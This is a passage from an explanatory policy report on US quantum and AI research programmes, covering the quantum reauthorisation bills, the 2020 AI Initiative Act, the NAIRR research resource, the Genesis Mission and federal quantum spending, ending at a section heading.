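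The NIST restriction has an exception for work on international standards, where American and Chinese engineers may have to sit on the same committees. The NSF restriction has no such exception, though NSF is less involved in standards. NSF would also have to give priority to countries that have signed a quantum cooperation statement with the United States. The House bill takes its definition of a country of concern from the CHIPS and Science Act, so the two lists could differ.

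### From committee to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that either chamber had voted on its bill. Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers introduce quantum initiative reauthorization* (2026) reported that the Senate bill was heading for a floor vote in April. The Lobby's tracking page for the House bill, *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act*, lists House passage as pending.

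In June, supporters of the House bill tried to pass it another way, by adding it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so members often attach other legislation to it, and the second quantum subcommittee was written into law that way in 2021. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, would add the House text, including provisions the science committee had added in April on helium-3, a scarce gas that helps cool some quantum computers. The sponsor's name is blank on the amendment. The Rules Committee normally decides which amendments to the defence bill the House may debate, and it is unclear whether this one got through. Congress was still considering the defence bill in early December, so supporters may have had another chance.

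The bills have little time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it. An earlier reauthorisation lapsed this way. The House science committee approved it on 29 November 2023 but did not file its formal report until July 2024, and CongressDocket's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act* shows no action after that. Axios' *House Science advances quantum reauthorization bill* (2023) noted at the time that House Republicans had little appetite for more spending. The bill had support from both parties, as the current ones do, but it never got a floor vote.

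Senators Mike Rounds and Richard Blumenthal introduced a companion bill for the Pentagon, the National Quantum Readiness Act, on 28 July 2026. It would turn two parts of the executive order into law and direct the department to support quantum technologies, according to the announcement, *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Bolster National Security* (South Dakota War College, 2026). The legislative tracker LegiPlex lists several narrower quantum bills, including one on regional hubs and another that would require progress reports on the workforce plan. Such bills may have a better chance as part of the reauthorisation. Blackburn took this route in the Senate, and the House committee absorbed what remained of a bill on the risks quantum computers pose to encryption.

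### An order or a law?

The executive order has moved much faster than the reauthorisation bills. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to report on a supply-chain plan, while the Senate bill would allow two years for a study and three for a plan. Congress has spent three years trying to renew the funding clauses that lapsed in 2023. But the order's quick results will mostly be plans, and agencies will need money to carry them out.

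Neither the order nor the bills would supply that money. The order contains no dollar figures and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The only cost it assigns to a particular department is the cost of its own publication, which DOE must pay. A reauthorisation would at least give the appropriations subcommittees a figure to start from.

A law would probably last longer than the executive order, which the next president could revoke on taking office in January 2029. The sensors are due before then, but the workforce institutes would need support for years afterwards, and the five-year plans run until about 2031. A law also limits what a president can change by order. President Biden could rewrite President Trump's order on the advisory committee, but he could not have abolished the committee that way, because the 2018 Act requires it. The call to reconstitute the committee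 suggests, though, that the Act could not keep it active.

If Congress passes a bill, agencies will have to reconcile it with the order. The order calls for a network of workforce institutes, whereas the bills would create a single coordinating hub. The order gives DOE a centre for assessing quantum computers, while the Senate bill would have NIST work with DARPA to research how to compare them. These provisions do not directly contradict each other, and the law would prevail if they did, but someone would still have to divide the responsibilities.

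Congress also has more ways to check on a law than on an order. Reports under the order go to the president through White House officials, and an agency that misses a deadline has disobeyed the president without necessarily breaking any law. The order's terms also bar anyone from using it as grounds to sue the government. The Senate bill would send reports directly to congressional committees, require yearly briefings on the NIST and NSF centres, and have GAO look for unnecessary paperwork. But it sets no penalty for missed deadlines, and the deadlines in the 2018 Act did not prevent long delays. Congress's strongest tool is probably still the annual appropriation, which it can use to press an agency for a report or a plan even if neither bill passes.

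## How does the United States coordinate its AI research?

Two years after the quantum law, Congress applied much the same design to AI. The *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. It provides for a coordinating office, an interagency committee, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the best-known part of the AI programme, gives researchers computing power, data and models. It has no law of its own, and the Act only ordered a study of it. Much of the programme's current direction comes from a plan the White House published in July 2025.

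### The AI Act beside the quantum Act

Some of the AI Act closely follows the quantum Act. Both aim at continued US leadership and set no technical target. Both have an interagency committee propose a joint budget to OMB. Even the paragraphs on travel expenses for advisory committee members are nearly identical. The table compares the main provisions of the AI Act, as they appear in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), with those of the quantum Act as Congress passed it:

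| Provision | Quantum Act (2018) | AI Act (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating office | Staff on loan from agencies, which must pay its costs | OSTP sets it up, estimates its costs and reports what each agency has agreed to pay |
| Interagency committee | Eight named members; heads of NIST, NSF and DOE are joint chairs | OSTP and each agency agree on membership; OSTP's director chairs it with Commerce, NSF or DOE in yearly rotation |
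| Strategic plan | Two five-year plans | One plan within two years, with an update at least every three years |
| Advisory committee | President appoints members; report at least every two years | Commerce secretary appoints members; report at least every three years |
| Research centres | Two to five each at NSF and DOE | No limit on number; any agency may fund them |
| Standards | Measurement research and an industry consortium at NIST | A voluntary NIST framework for managing AI risks |
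| Funding clauses | "Up to" set sums from existing budgets, 2019 to 2023 | Conventional authorisations for NSF and DOE, 2021 to 2025 |
| End date | 21 December 2029, unless the president extends it | 1 January 2031, with no power to extend it |

OSTP has more formal control over the AI programme than over the quantum one. Its director is a permanent co-chair of the AI committee and chooses the other co-chair. The committee's looser membership suits a technology that almost any department might use, but no agency apart from OSTP has a permanent seat. The AI office also has a narrower job than the quantum office. It supports the committees, deals with outside enquiries and promotes the use of research results across government, but the Act does not require it to encourage agencies to run joint grant competitions.

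The AI Act is clearer than the quantum Act about how to judge success. Its interagency committee must set "goals, priorities, and metrics" in the strategic plan, and the advisory committee must review progress against those metrics. But the AI Act drops the yearly progress analysis that earlier technology laws required, and its annual report to Congress has to cover only spending and the research institutes. That report goes to 15 congressional committees, while the quantum report must go to three, which gives some idea of how many committees have an interest in AI.

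Congress also paid more attention to AI's effects on people. An institute that works on a particular sector, such as health or farming, must study the ethical, social, safety and security implications of using AI there. The advisory committee must include members from civil society and have a subcommittee on law enforcement that covers issues such as bias in facial recognition. The committee must also advise on progress towards artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

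The two laws use standards for different purposes. The quantum consortium identifies what a young industry needs to grow, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations deal with systems they may already be using. The framework is voluntary for companies, but the AI Act requires DOE to review its own risk policies and, where necessary, issue new ones consistent with the framework.

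The AI Act authorised $868 million for NSF's AI research and education in fiscal 2021, rising to about $1.06 billion in fiscal 2025. DOE's ceiling rose from $200 million to $262 million over the same period. These authorisations expired on 30 September 2025, but the Act's bodies and research duties remain in law, as do those of the quantum programme.

The Act required NSF to run a five-year pilot that awarded grants based on brief proposals and internal review, with AI as the first topic. The National Quantum Initiative has no equivalent provision. Congress seems to have recognised that ordinary peer review might be too slow for AI.

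### The office, the advisers and the missing strategy

OSTP set up the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021, within weeks of the Act. The White House described it as the "central hub" for federal AI research and policy. It is unclear whether the office still operates as a separate body. The 2024 edition of the U.S. Code still requires it, but the law lets OSTP's director "establish or designate" an office, so existing staff could take on the work. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, describes OSTP itself as the coordinator.

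OSTP has few people to coordinate AI research. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), OSTP's own budget covered an estimated 33 full-time positions in fiscal 2026, up from 24 the year before. These staff also handle quantum technology, nuclear energy and the rest of science policy.

It is also unclear whether the National AI Advisory Committee still meets. Most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them, but Congress exempted this one, so it should exist until the initiative ends. However, the exemption does not require the commerce secretary to keep its seats filled. The quantum advisory committee has a similar exemption and still needed "reconstitution" in 2026.

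The research strategy is probably out of date too. The latest full National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan appears to be the Biden administration's, from May 2023, so an update would have been due by May 2026. NSF asked the public for ideas for a new plan in April 2025. The House committee's January 2026 briefing mentions this request but no finished plan, and the White House list of OSTP announcements from late May to the end of October 2026 doesn't include one. The 2023 plan therefore still seems to be the official one, though the administration has different priorities.

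### The AI institutes

An AI institute is a group of universities and other partners that works on one theme, usually for five years at a time. NSF announced the first institutes in 2020, before the Act passed, so Congress again gave a legal basis to something that already existed. The NSF AI Institutes Virtual Organization, which connects the institutes, counts 29, funded mainly by NSF and the Department of Agriculture.

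In 2025, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and the connecting organisation, with Capital One and Intel as partners. Two institutes were new, one led by Cornell University on finding new materials and one led by Brown University on safer AI assistants. The other three were renewals from the 2020 group. One of these, at the University of Colorado Boulder, had developed AI tools that help groups of pupils work together. Its tools and teaching materials had benefited more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators.

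DOE renewed all five of its quantum centres in 2025, but FedScoop reported that NSF did not renew AI2ES, an institute led by the University of Oklahoma that applies AI to weather and coastal science. Its researchers said the decision would harm their work and the supply of trained people. AI2ES had one more year to spend its remaining funds, according to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), so the count of 29 may include an institute that has closed or is about to.

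The grant-writing software company Granted also reported that NSF renewed two more institutes in 2026. One works on optimisation, such as planning deliveries or running a power grid, and received $20 million to continue until 2031. The other combines AI with physics and will get about $25 million. NSF's last call for new institutes covered awards for fiscal 2024 and 2025. It had no open competition in September 2026, so for now the network has no obvious way to add institutes or replace any that close.

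### How NAIRR went from a study to a service

Training or even testing a large AI model can take more computing power than a university department can afford. The 2020 Act therefore created a task force to study whether the government should provide a shared resource. The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The heads of OSTP and NSF, or their designees, led it. The Act required the task force to plan the resource's ownership, security, privacy protections and long-term funding, and then disband.

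The task force's final report, in January 2023, proposed that NSF host NAIRR and that a separate, non-governmental organisation run it day to day. A steering committee of federal agencies would set its direction. The operator would bring together supercomputers, commercial cloud services and datasets from many providers, rather than own most of the computers itself, and researchers would reach them through one website. The estimated cost was $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing and data, with $750 million every two years to keep the equipment reasonably modern. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year.

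NSF launched a two-year pilot in January 2024 without waiting for that money, relying heavily on contributions from other agencies and companies. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the pilot as a "stitched-together federation" of federal supercomputers, cloud credits, datasets and pretrained models, run by a small NSF team.

Researchers apply to NAIRR to use these resources rather than for a cash grant. Granted says NAIRR allocates them in a monthly cycle, separate from NSF's grant competitions. A protein biologist, for example, might ask for time on a federal supercomputer to train a model, or for credits to run an existing model on a company's cloud. If her application succeeded, she would presumably still need another grant to pay her staff.

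Participating companies include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counts 28 private contributors and 13 federal agencies in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Donated computing lets NSF offer much more than it could buy, and companies gain users who learn on their products. But part of the resource's capacity then depends on the companies, which could donate less when their own customers need the same chips. This risk is greater for a permanent service than for a two-year trial.

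Published figures for the pilot's reach differ, partly because they count different things. The Wilson Center reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and NSF reports over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators in the pilot's first two and a half years. Even the highest figure is small for a country with thousands of universities and colleges.

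### The operations centre

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF was slow to arrange a successor. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for an operations centre in September 2025, with full proposals due on 4 February 2026. The pilot kept running past its planned end date.

On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the five-year, $35 million award. It will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch, who works for the San Diego centre, the two will build a single NAIRR website, coordinate the providers, train users and move suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent service. The Texas centre will adapt software that already gives researchers access to other national computing systems.

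This is close to the operator the task force had in mind, but the award averages only $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force thought the operator would need. It pays for running NAIRR rather than for many new computers, so researchers will still depend on agencies and companies for most of their computing.

NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, which will give researchers computing power and data and train people to use them. The operations centre will coordinate with these hubs and with two NSF programmes on scientific data.

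### What the AI Action Plan changed

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. OSTP led work on the plan, which contains 103 recommendations on subjects from research to energy and exports. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) kept NAIRR but called for a "lean and sustainable" way to run it, with more computing, models and data from technology companies. Zhang (2025) reported that by the end of July, NSF had promised to announce the next phase of NAIRR within weeks.

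The plan also gave NSF, DARPA and the federal AI testing centre at NIST new research priorities: interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), keeping those systems under human control, and making them able to resist attack. It recommends laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with the help of AI. NSF first offered up to $100 million for a network of these laboratories, and by August 2026 it had announced $380 million of its own money and about $20 million from philanthropists.

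Other ideas have made less progress. The plan proposed a financial market in computing power, where a university or start-up could buy computing time for immediate use or fix a price for later, as an airline can with fuel. A year later, the Wilson Center found no such federal market, although NVIDIA and six financial institutions had agreed in principle to set up private financing for computing. More generally, it found the clearest progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by publishing something.

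The plan asks NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework, which NIST can do fairly easily because the framework is voluntary. But the 2020 Act still requires the national research strategy to cover ethical, environmental and bias issues, among others, so OSTP could not simply leave these out of a new strategy.

Later orders have changed the programme further. An August 2025 order requires senior appointees to review discretionary grants across the government. The order cannot remove the peer review that the 2020 AI Act requires for the institutes, but it can add another stage at which an award might fail. In November 2025, the Genesis Mission put DOE at the centre of a separate programme for AI in science, although the Act had authorised about four times as much funding for AI work at NSF as at DOE. NSF has since joined the mission, which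 now involves more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

### How much of this rests on law?

The AI Action Plan is a statement of policy, and a later president could drop it without asking Congress. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Written Submission for the Record* (2026) argued that many of the plan's initiatives rely heavily on executive-branch coordination and that Congress should give them a firmer basis by renewing the 2020 Act. The Wilson Center also thinks much of the remaining work needs appropriations or lasting authority from Congress.

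The research programmes themselves have a stronger legal position. The 2020 Act directs NSF to fund AI research and to "ensure adequate access" to the necessary infrastructure, and it mentions partnerships with companies for cloud computing. NSF can therefore run something like NAIRR under existing law, but it is not obliged to run NAIRR in particular, or at any given size. Government Executive describes the resource as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work, but the only fixed commitment to the operations centre is a five-year award, and a future NSF director could let it end.

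An institution created by law can also stop working. A 1950 law created the National Science Board, which governs NSF and approves its major awards. President Trump dismissed all 22 of its members in April 2026, and every seat was still empty in early July.

Congress has started to write parts of the programme into law. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act, which would formally establish NAIRR, and the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would amend the 2020 Act to give the testing centre a legal basis. Both were approved 29 to 0. Others deal with AI education, government datasets and the reporting of flaws in AI systems. The committee said in January that it planned to renew the 2020 Act, and these separate bills may be an easier way to get some of the same results.

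The CREATE AI Act has support from both parties but has not yet become law. The committee also approved it in 2024, and Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress. After the June vote, it still had to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in January.

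## What is the Genesis Mission, and who is answerable for it?

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science, on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order calls for a single computing platform that combines the government's scientific datasets with AI models. Agencies are to use it on a list of national challenges in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. Unlike NAIRR, which gives researchers computing power for their own questions, Genesis starts from problems the government wants solved. The administration compares the mission with the Manhattan Project, but the order commits no money, as McKenzie noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

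### Two leaders

The order splits leadership between two officials. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, implements the mission within DOE and operates the platform. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who also directs OSTP, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. Wright has made Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, the mission's director.

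This split made sense when Genesis was mostly a DOE programme, but other departments now have large parts in it. In the challenge on childhood cancer, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services is meant to provide patient data and DOE the supercomputers. If the data came late, Gil could not order the health department to release it. Kratsios can issue guidance but controls neither department's budget. Only the president has authority over everyone involved.

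The administration has been inconsistent about who leads the mission. DOE called it a national effort "led by the Department of Energy" in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), while the White House described it in July 2026 as "led by the White House".

Genesis also has fewer outside checks than the programmes that Congress set up. The order creates no advisory committee and requires no report to Congress. The energy secretary must report to the president every year, but the report goes through Kratsios and OMB's director, so one of the mission's leaders writes the main assessment and the other passes it on. Congress can still call officials to testify. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil appeared before the House Science Committee within three weeks of the launch.

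### How the platform is supposed to work

The order calls the mission's infrastructure the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to include:

- supercomputers at DOE's national laboratories and secure cloud computing;
- AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own;
- federal, commercial and computer-generated datasets;
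- tools for running automated laboratories and factories.

The Genesis Mission aims to join AI models, supercomputers and robotic laboratories into a loop. Suppose a team wants an alloy that can survive inside a fusion reactor. An AI model could propose thousands of candidates, and a supercomputer could simulate them and discard most. A robotic laboratory would then make and test the best few and send the results back to improve the model.

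DOE showed an early version of the Genesis Mission platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration came after several delays and turned out to be a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed a "Model Access Gateway", where researchers can use a commercial AI model of their choice without a separate purchase. Users can also access laboratory datasets and simulation tools, and connect their own tools.

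The other main feature was a single login for every partner institution. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said this had been both a technical and an administrative problem, and that her team had spent several months on it. Preparing existing datasets for AI may take longer. Gil said in November that it still required a "huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

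### The first year's deadlines

The order set six main deadlines for the energy secretary in the first year:

| Due | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser at least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February and had 33 by July |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing resources | Outcome unclear |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely | Outcome unclear |
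| 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories and factories that AI could direct | Outcome unclear |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a working platform for at least one challenge | Video demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president | DOE published a fact sheet that day; no sign of the report itself |

Where the outcome is unclear, DOE may still have met the deadline, because the order did not require it to publish its inventories or reviews. The February list, which Zhang (2026) covered in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, was probably on time, because the order gave Kratsios another 30 days to expand the secretary's first version and DOE published the list within that period.

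The August deadline was easy to meet because the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, subject to available money. The video came a month early, but it is unclear whether DOE has formally declared that the platform works for any particular challenge.

The annual report is supposed to cover "measurable scientific advances", along with the state of the platform, its users and its partnerships. The public fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), leads instead with 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating agencies and a new supercomputer called Lux. These figures show that DOE has moved quickly. But most of the projects were only a few months old, so it was too early to expect many scientific results.

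### Choosing and paying for projects

The first money came from funds DOE already had. In December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million for AI models and the platform, drawn from that year's tax law and other appropriations (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Most of the projects were at national laboratories, and Zhang reported that Argonne received $30 million.

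An open Department of Energy competition followed in March 2026, offering $293.76 million across 21 areas, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). Small teams could apply for nine-month first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000, and larger teams for three-year second-phase awards of $6 million to $15 million.

DOE received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July it selected 278 projects after a merit review, most of them in the first phase. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). DOE selected about 6% of submissions, though the submission count may include letters of intent as well as full applications.

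In October, DOE announced another 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six more in the first phase. The second-phase projects in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) mostly build tools and data that other researchers could use. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop shared software to design and run particle accelerators. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a digital twin of its experimental fusion machine, which is a computer model detailed enough to test changes before making them on the real one.

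The July and October awards add up to more than DOE advertised. FedScoop put the July selections at $250 million, so the total would be about $409 million. The department may have added money, or the larger figure may include later years that Congress has not yet funded. DOE also says it can cancel a selection during negotiations.

First-phase teams have until 17 December 2026 to apply for second-phase money, according to *The Genesis Mission*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of the competition. Even a team that started work on the day of the July announcement would have less than five of its nine months to produce results to support its application.

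The largest project is Prometheus, a three-year, $60 million effort led by Idaho National Laboratory with 32 partners. It received four times the advertised maximum for a second-phase award. Prometheus will use AI to help design, license, manufacture, build and operate nuclear reactors, with people checking the work. It aims to halve development times and operating costs, as Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

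Prometheus at least has a checkable target. Engineers could compare how long a set of licensing documents takes to prepare today with how long it takes using the new tools. But a reactor usually takes much longer than three years to develop, so the award will probably end before anyone knows whether the full process takes half as long. Faster paperwork would also help less if regulators still took as long to review it, or if construction remained the main cause of delay.

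Other agencies pay for their own parts of the mission. In July, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, but it said the agencies' contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so the total is a poor guide to how much new money researchers will get. The mission also extends abroad. In June, DOE and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion research effort that will begin with automated laboratories, according to the Potomac Officers Club, an events organiser for government contractors.

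### What the AI companies supply

Companies take part mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE set up in February 2026. In July the consortium included all 17 of DOE's national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofit organisations and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Gil told Wilkinson in November that it had grown to around 70 participants.

In October, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, roughly eight times what DOE had advertised for its research competition. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. These sums are hard to compare with a government grant because a credit may cost a company much less to provide than its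 listed price, and a laboratory cannot use it to pay a technician.

The companies presumably expect something in return. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at Thoughtworks, a consultancy outside the mission, said that they were investing now and that "the revenue will flow" later, as Host reported in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (2026). The competition also gave companies a place in the research, because large teams had to include a private-sector partner. The July projects involve 157 companies and 142 universities.

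Sengupta said DOE uses several kinds of agreement with companies. They include cooperative research agreements, in which a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together, and "other transactions", which are more flexible than ordinary government contracts. The terms may therefore differ a good deal between partners.

The executive order does not settle who owns the results, but it requires the energy secretary to write clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments. Ownership of these inventions could be hard to decide. If a university team used a company's model and a federal dataset to find a new battery material, and a robot at a national laboratory made the first sample, all the organisations involved might want a share of the patent.

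Secrecy could also conflict with Gil's view of good science. He and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* that researchers who use AI should make their data, methods, code and outputs available for public scrutiny, McKenzie reported. A commercial AI model makes this harder, because other scientists may not be able to repeat the work if the company withdraws the model or keeps its details secret.

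The platform is not open to the public. Funded teams get access, and the single login is meant to cover other partner institutions, including laboratories and private businesses. The order requires DOE to vet outside users and hold them to rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The government may eventually widen access. Ethan Klein, the federal chief technology officer, said that in the coming years "any federally funded researcher" would use AI throughout the research process, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*.

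### Could anyone tell if scientific productivity doubled?

The mission's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from DOE's launch statement. It implies growth of about 7% a year. The executive order does not include this goal and refers only to multiplying the return on public research spending.

Officials have since described the goal in different ways. In March 2026, Gil spoke of doubling the productivity and impact of research spending, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In July, the White House wrote of doubling the country's research "output". These are different targets because if the government halved spending and results stayed the same, productivity would double but output would not change.

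Neither the order nor the launch statement defines productivity or gives a starting value, and it is unclear whether DOE has done either since. None of the obvious measures is very good. Scientific papers are easy to count, but AI makes them easier to write, so their number could double without many more discoveries. Patents partly reflect companies' legal strategies. Economic growth has many other causes and may come decades after a discovery.

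Measuring particular tasks would be more practical. DOE could record how long it takes to design a chip or test a material, and what it costs, before and after a team starts using the platform. It would also need a comparison group, since scientists can use AI without Genesis. The competition could provide one. It drew more than 5,000 submissions, so many good teams probably narrowly missed an award, and DOE could compare their later work with that of the teams that narrowly won.

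Large gains on one task may do little for research as a whole. Gil has talked of accelerating research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). But if data analysis takes a quarter of a project's time, doing it a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about 1.3 times as fast. To double the overall speed, AI would have to take over or shorten at least half the work. Experiments are often the slow part, which is a good reason for the order's emphasis on automated laboratories.

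Gil has also given Axios three targets that are easier to check. He wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. The quantum target now has its own programme, Quantum Genesis. For the training target, DOE launched a graduate fellowship in October, a kind of programme the executive order had asked for. Even if the country met all three targets, it would be hard to tell how much Genesis had contributed.

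### Supporters, critics and the rest of the science budget

The main argument for Genesis is that the government already owns much of what AI-assisted science needs but has scattered it across agencies. A university team would struggle to negotiate separately for a supercomputer, a federal dataset and a commercial model. The number of applications suggests many researchers want this kind of help, though they may also have applied because they were short of other funding.

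Some supporters worry more about the agencies than the technology. *Trump's Genesis Mission Needs the One Thing Washington Hates*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, predicts that agencies will resist because they have incompatible systems and guard their data. It also predicts that some officials will say they need bigger budgets before they can act. The "one thing" in the title is accountability.

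Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that a shortage of funding was keeping it from having as much impact as it should. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft in November offered up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Gil also told Axios for *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that he wants a law to give the mission a permanent basis.

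Critics told Axios that the administration's research goals were hard to reconcile with its cuts to federal science agencies. This seems a particularly serious problem for Genesis, because AI models for science learn from experiments and observations, many of which federal agencies pay for. The universities that lead most of the July projects also depend on these agencies to train their staff. A cut to an ordinary research programme could therefore leave the mission with less data and fewer people in a few years.

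There is also a dispute over whether Genesis is taking money from other DOE research. Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The answer partly depends on what counts as a diversion. If a physics programme keeps the same budget but gives more of it to AI projects, a physicist who doesn't use AI has less chance of a grant. To settle this, DOE would have to publish what each programme spent on Genesis and what that money would otherwise have funded.

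## How much do the quantum and AI programmes cost?

The cost of a federal programme can mean the amount Congress authorises, the amount it appropriates or the amount agencies spend. The 2018 National Quantum Initiative Act authorised about $1.275 billion over five years, but agencies recorded about $4.1 billion of quantum spending in the same period. Federal AI research costs roughly four times as much per year as quantum research, though the AI figure depends heavily on what agencies count as AI.

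In the official AI crosscut, the "actual" figure for a past year is the final budget authority, which is the amount agencies were allowed to commit. Calling this amount "spent" can be misleading, because agencies may pay out the money years later.

### The quantum Act's $1.275 billion

The authorised total comes from three ceilings, which applied in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023:

| Agency | Annual ceiling | Over five years |
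|---|---|---|
| NIST | $80 million | $400 million |
| NSF | $10 million for each of up to five centres | $250 million |
| DOE | $25 million for each of up to five centres | $625 million |
| Total | $255 million | $1.275 billion |

ITIF's *The US Approach to Quantum Policy* (2023) puts the maximum funding under the National Quantum Initiative Act at just over $1.2 billion, assuming that NSF and DOE each support five centres at the full rate. The Act allowed as few as two centres each, which would have cut the maximum to $750 million. All of the money was to come from the agencies' existing budgets.

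NSF used only about half of its ceiling. It put $125 million over five years into five quantum institutes, or $5 million a year for each, according to *U.S. Federal Investments in Quantum Technology Research and Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. DOE came much closer to its ceiling, with $575 million for the first five years of its centres, or $23 million a year for each.

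### Why agencies spent three times as much

The Act requires an annual report, which includes a budget crosscut that OMB compiles from agency figures. The latest edition is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024). In March 2026, GAO found no newer data.

| Fiscal year | Federal quantum research | Type of figure |
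|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $456 million | Recorded spending |
| 2020 | $690 million | Recorded spending |
| 2021 | $851 million | Recorded spending |
| 2022 | $1,041 million | Recorded spending |
| 2023 | $1,036 million | Recorded spending |
| 2024 | $1,006 million | Enacted |
| 2025 | $998 million | Requested |

The gap exists mainly because the two totals cover different things. The crosscut includes the work under the Act's ceilings, but also ordinary research grants at NSF and DOE, and quantum research at NASA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. In fiscal 2023, for example, Congress gave DOE $245 million for quantum research, of which $125 million was for the five centres, according to Federal Budget IQ (2023), a budget news service. Nearly half of DOE's money was therefore outside the Act's ceilings.

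Much of this work also predates the Act. Agencies spent $456 million in fiscal 2019, before DOE set up any of its centres, and the Department of Defense had funded quantum research for decades. Annual spending then rose by $580 million in four years. The activities under the ceilings could account for at most $255 million of that increase, so more than half of it must have come from other programmes. The National Science and Technology Council credits the NQI with catalysing the growth. This is plausible because a high-profile law can help an agency argue for a bigger budget, but some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

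The crosscut's total may be too low. It leaves out the Coordination Office, because other agencies lend the staff. The council also describes quantum research at the National Security Agency (NSA) and at IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, but does not name either as a contributor to the total.

*President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (White House, 2026) credits Trump with doubling the federal quantum research budget. Spending in fiscal 2021, the last year for which he signed appropriations in his first term, was 87% above the 2019 level. It rose to more than double the 2019 level in 2022. An earlier starting year might support the claim better. Since 2022, total spending has been flat or slightly down, so it has fallen after inflation.

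### Who gets the quantum money

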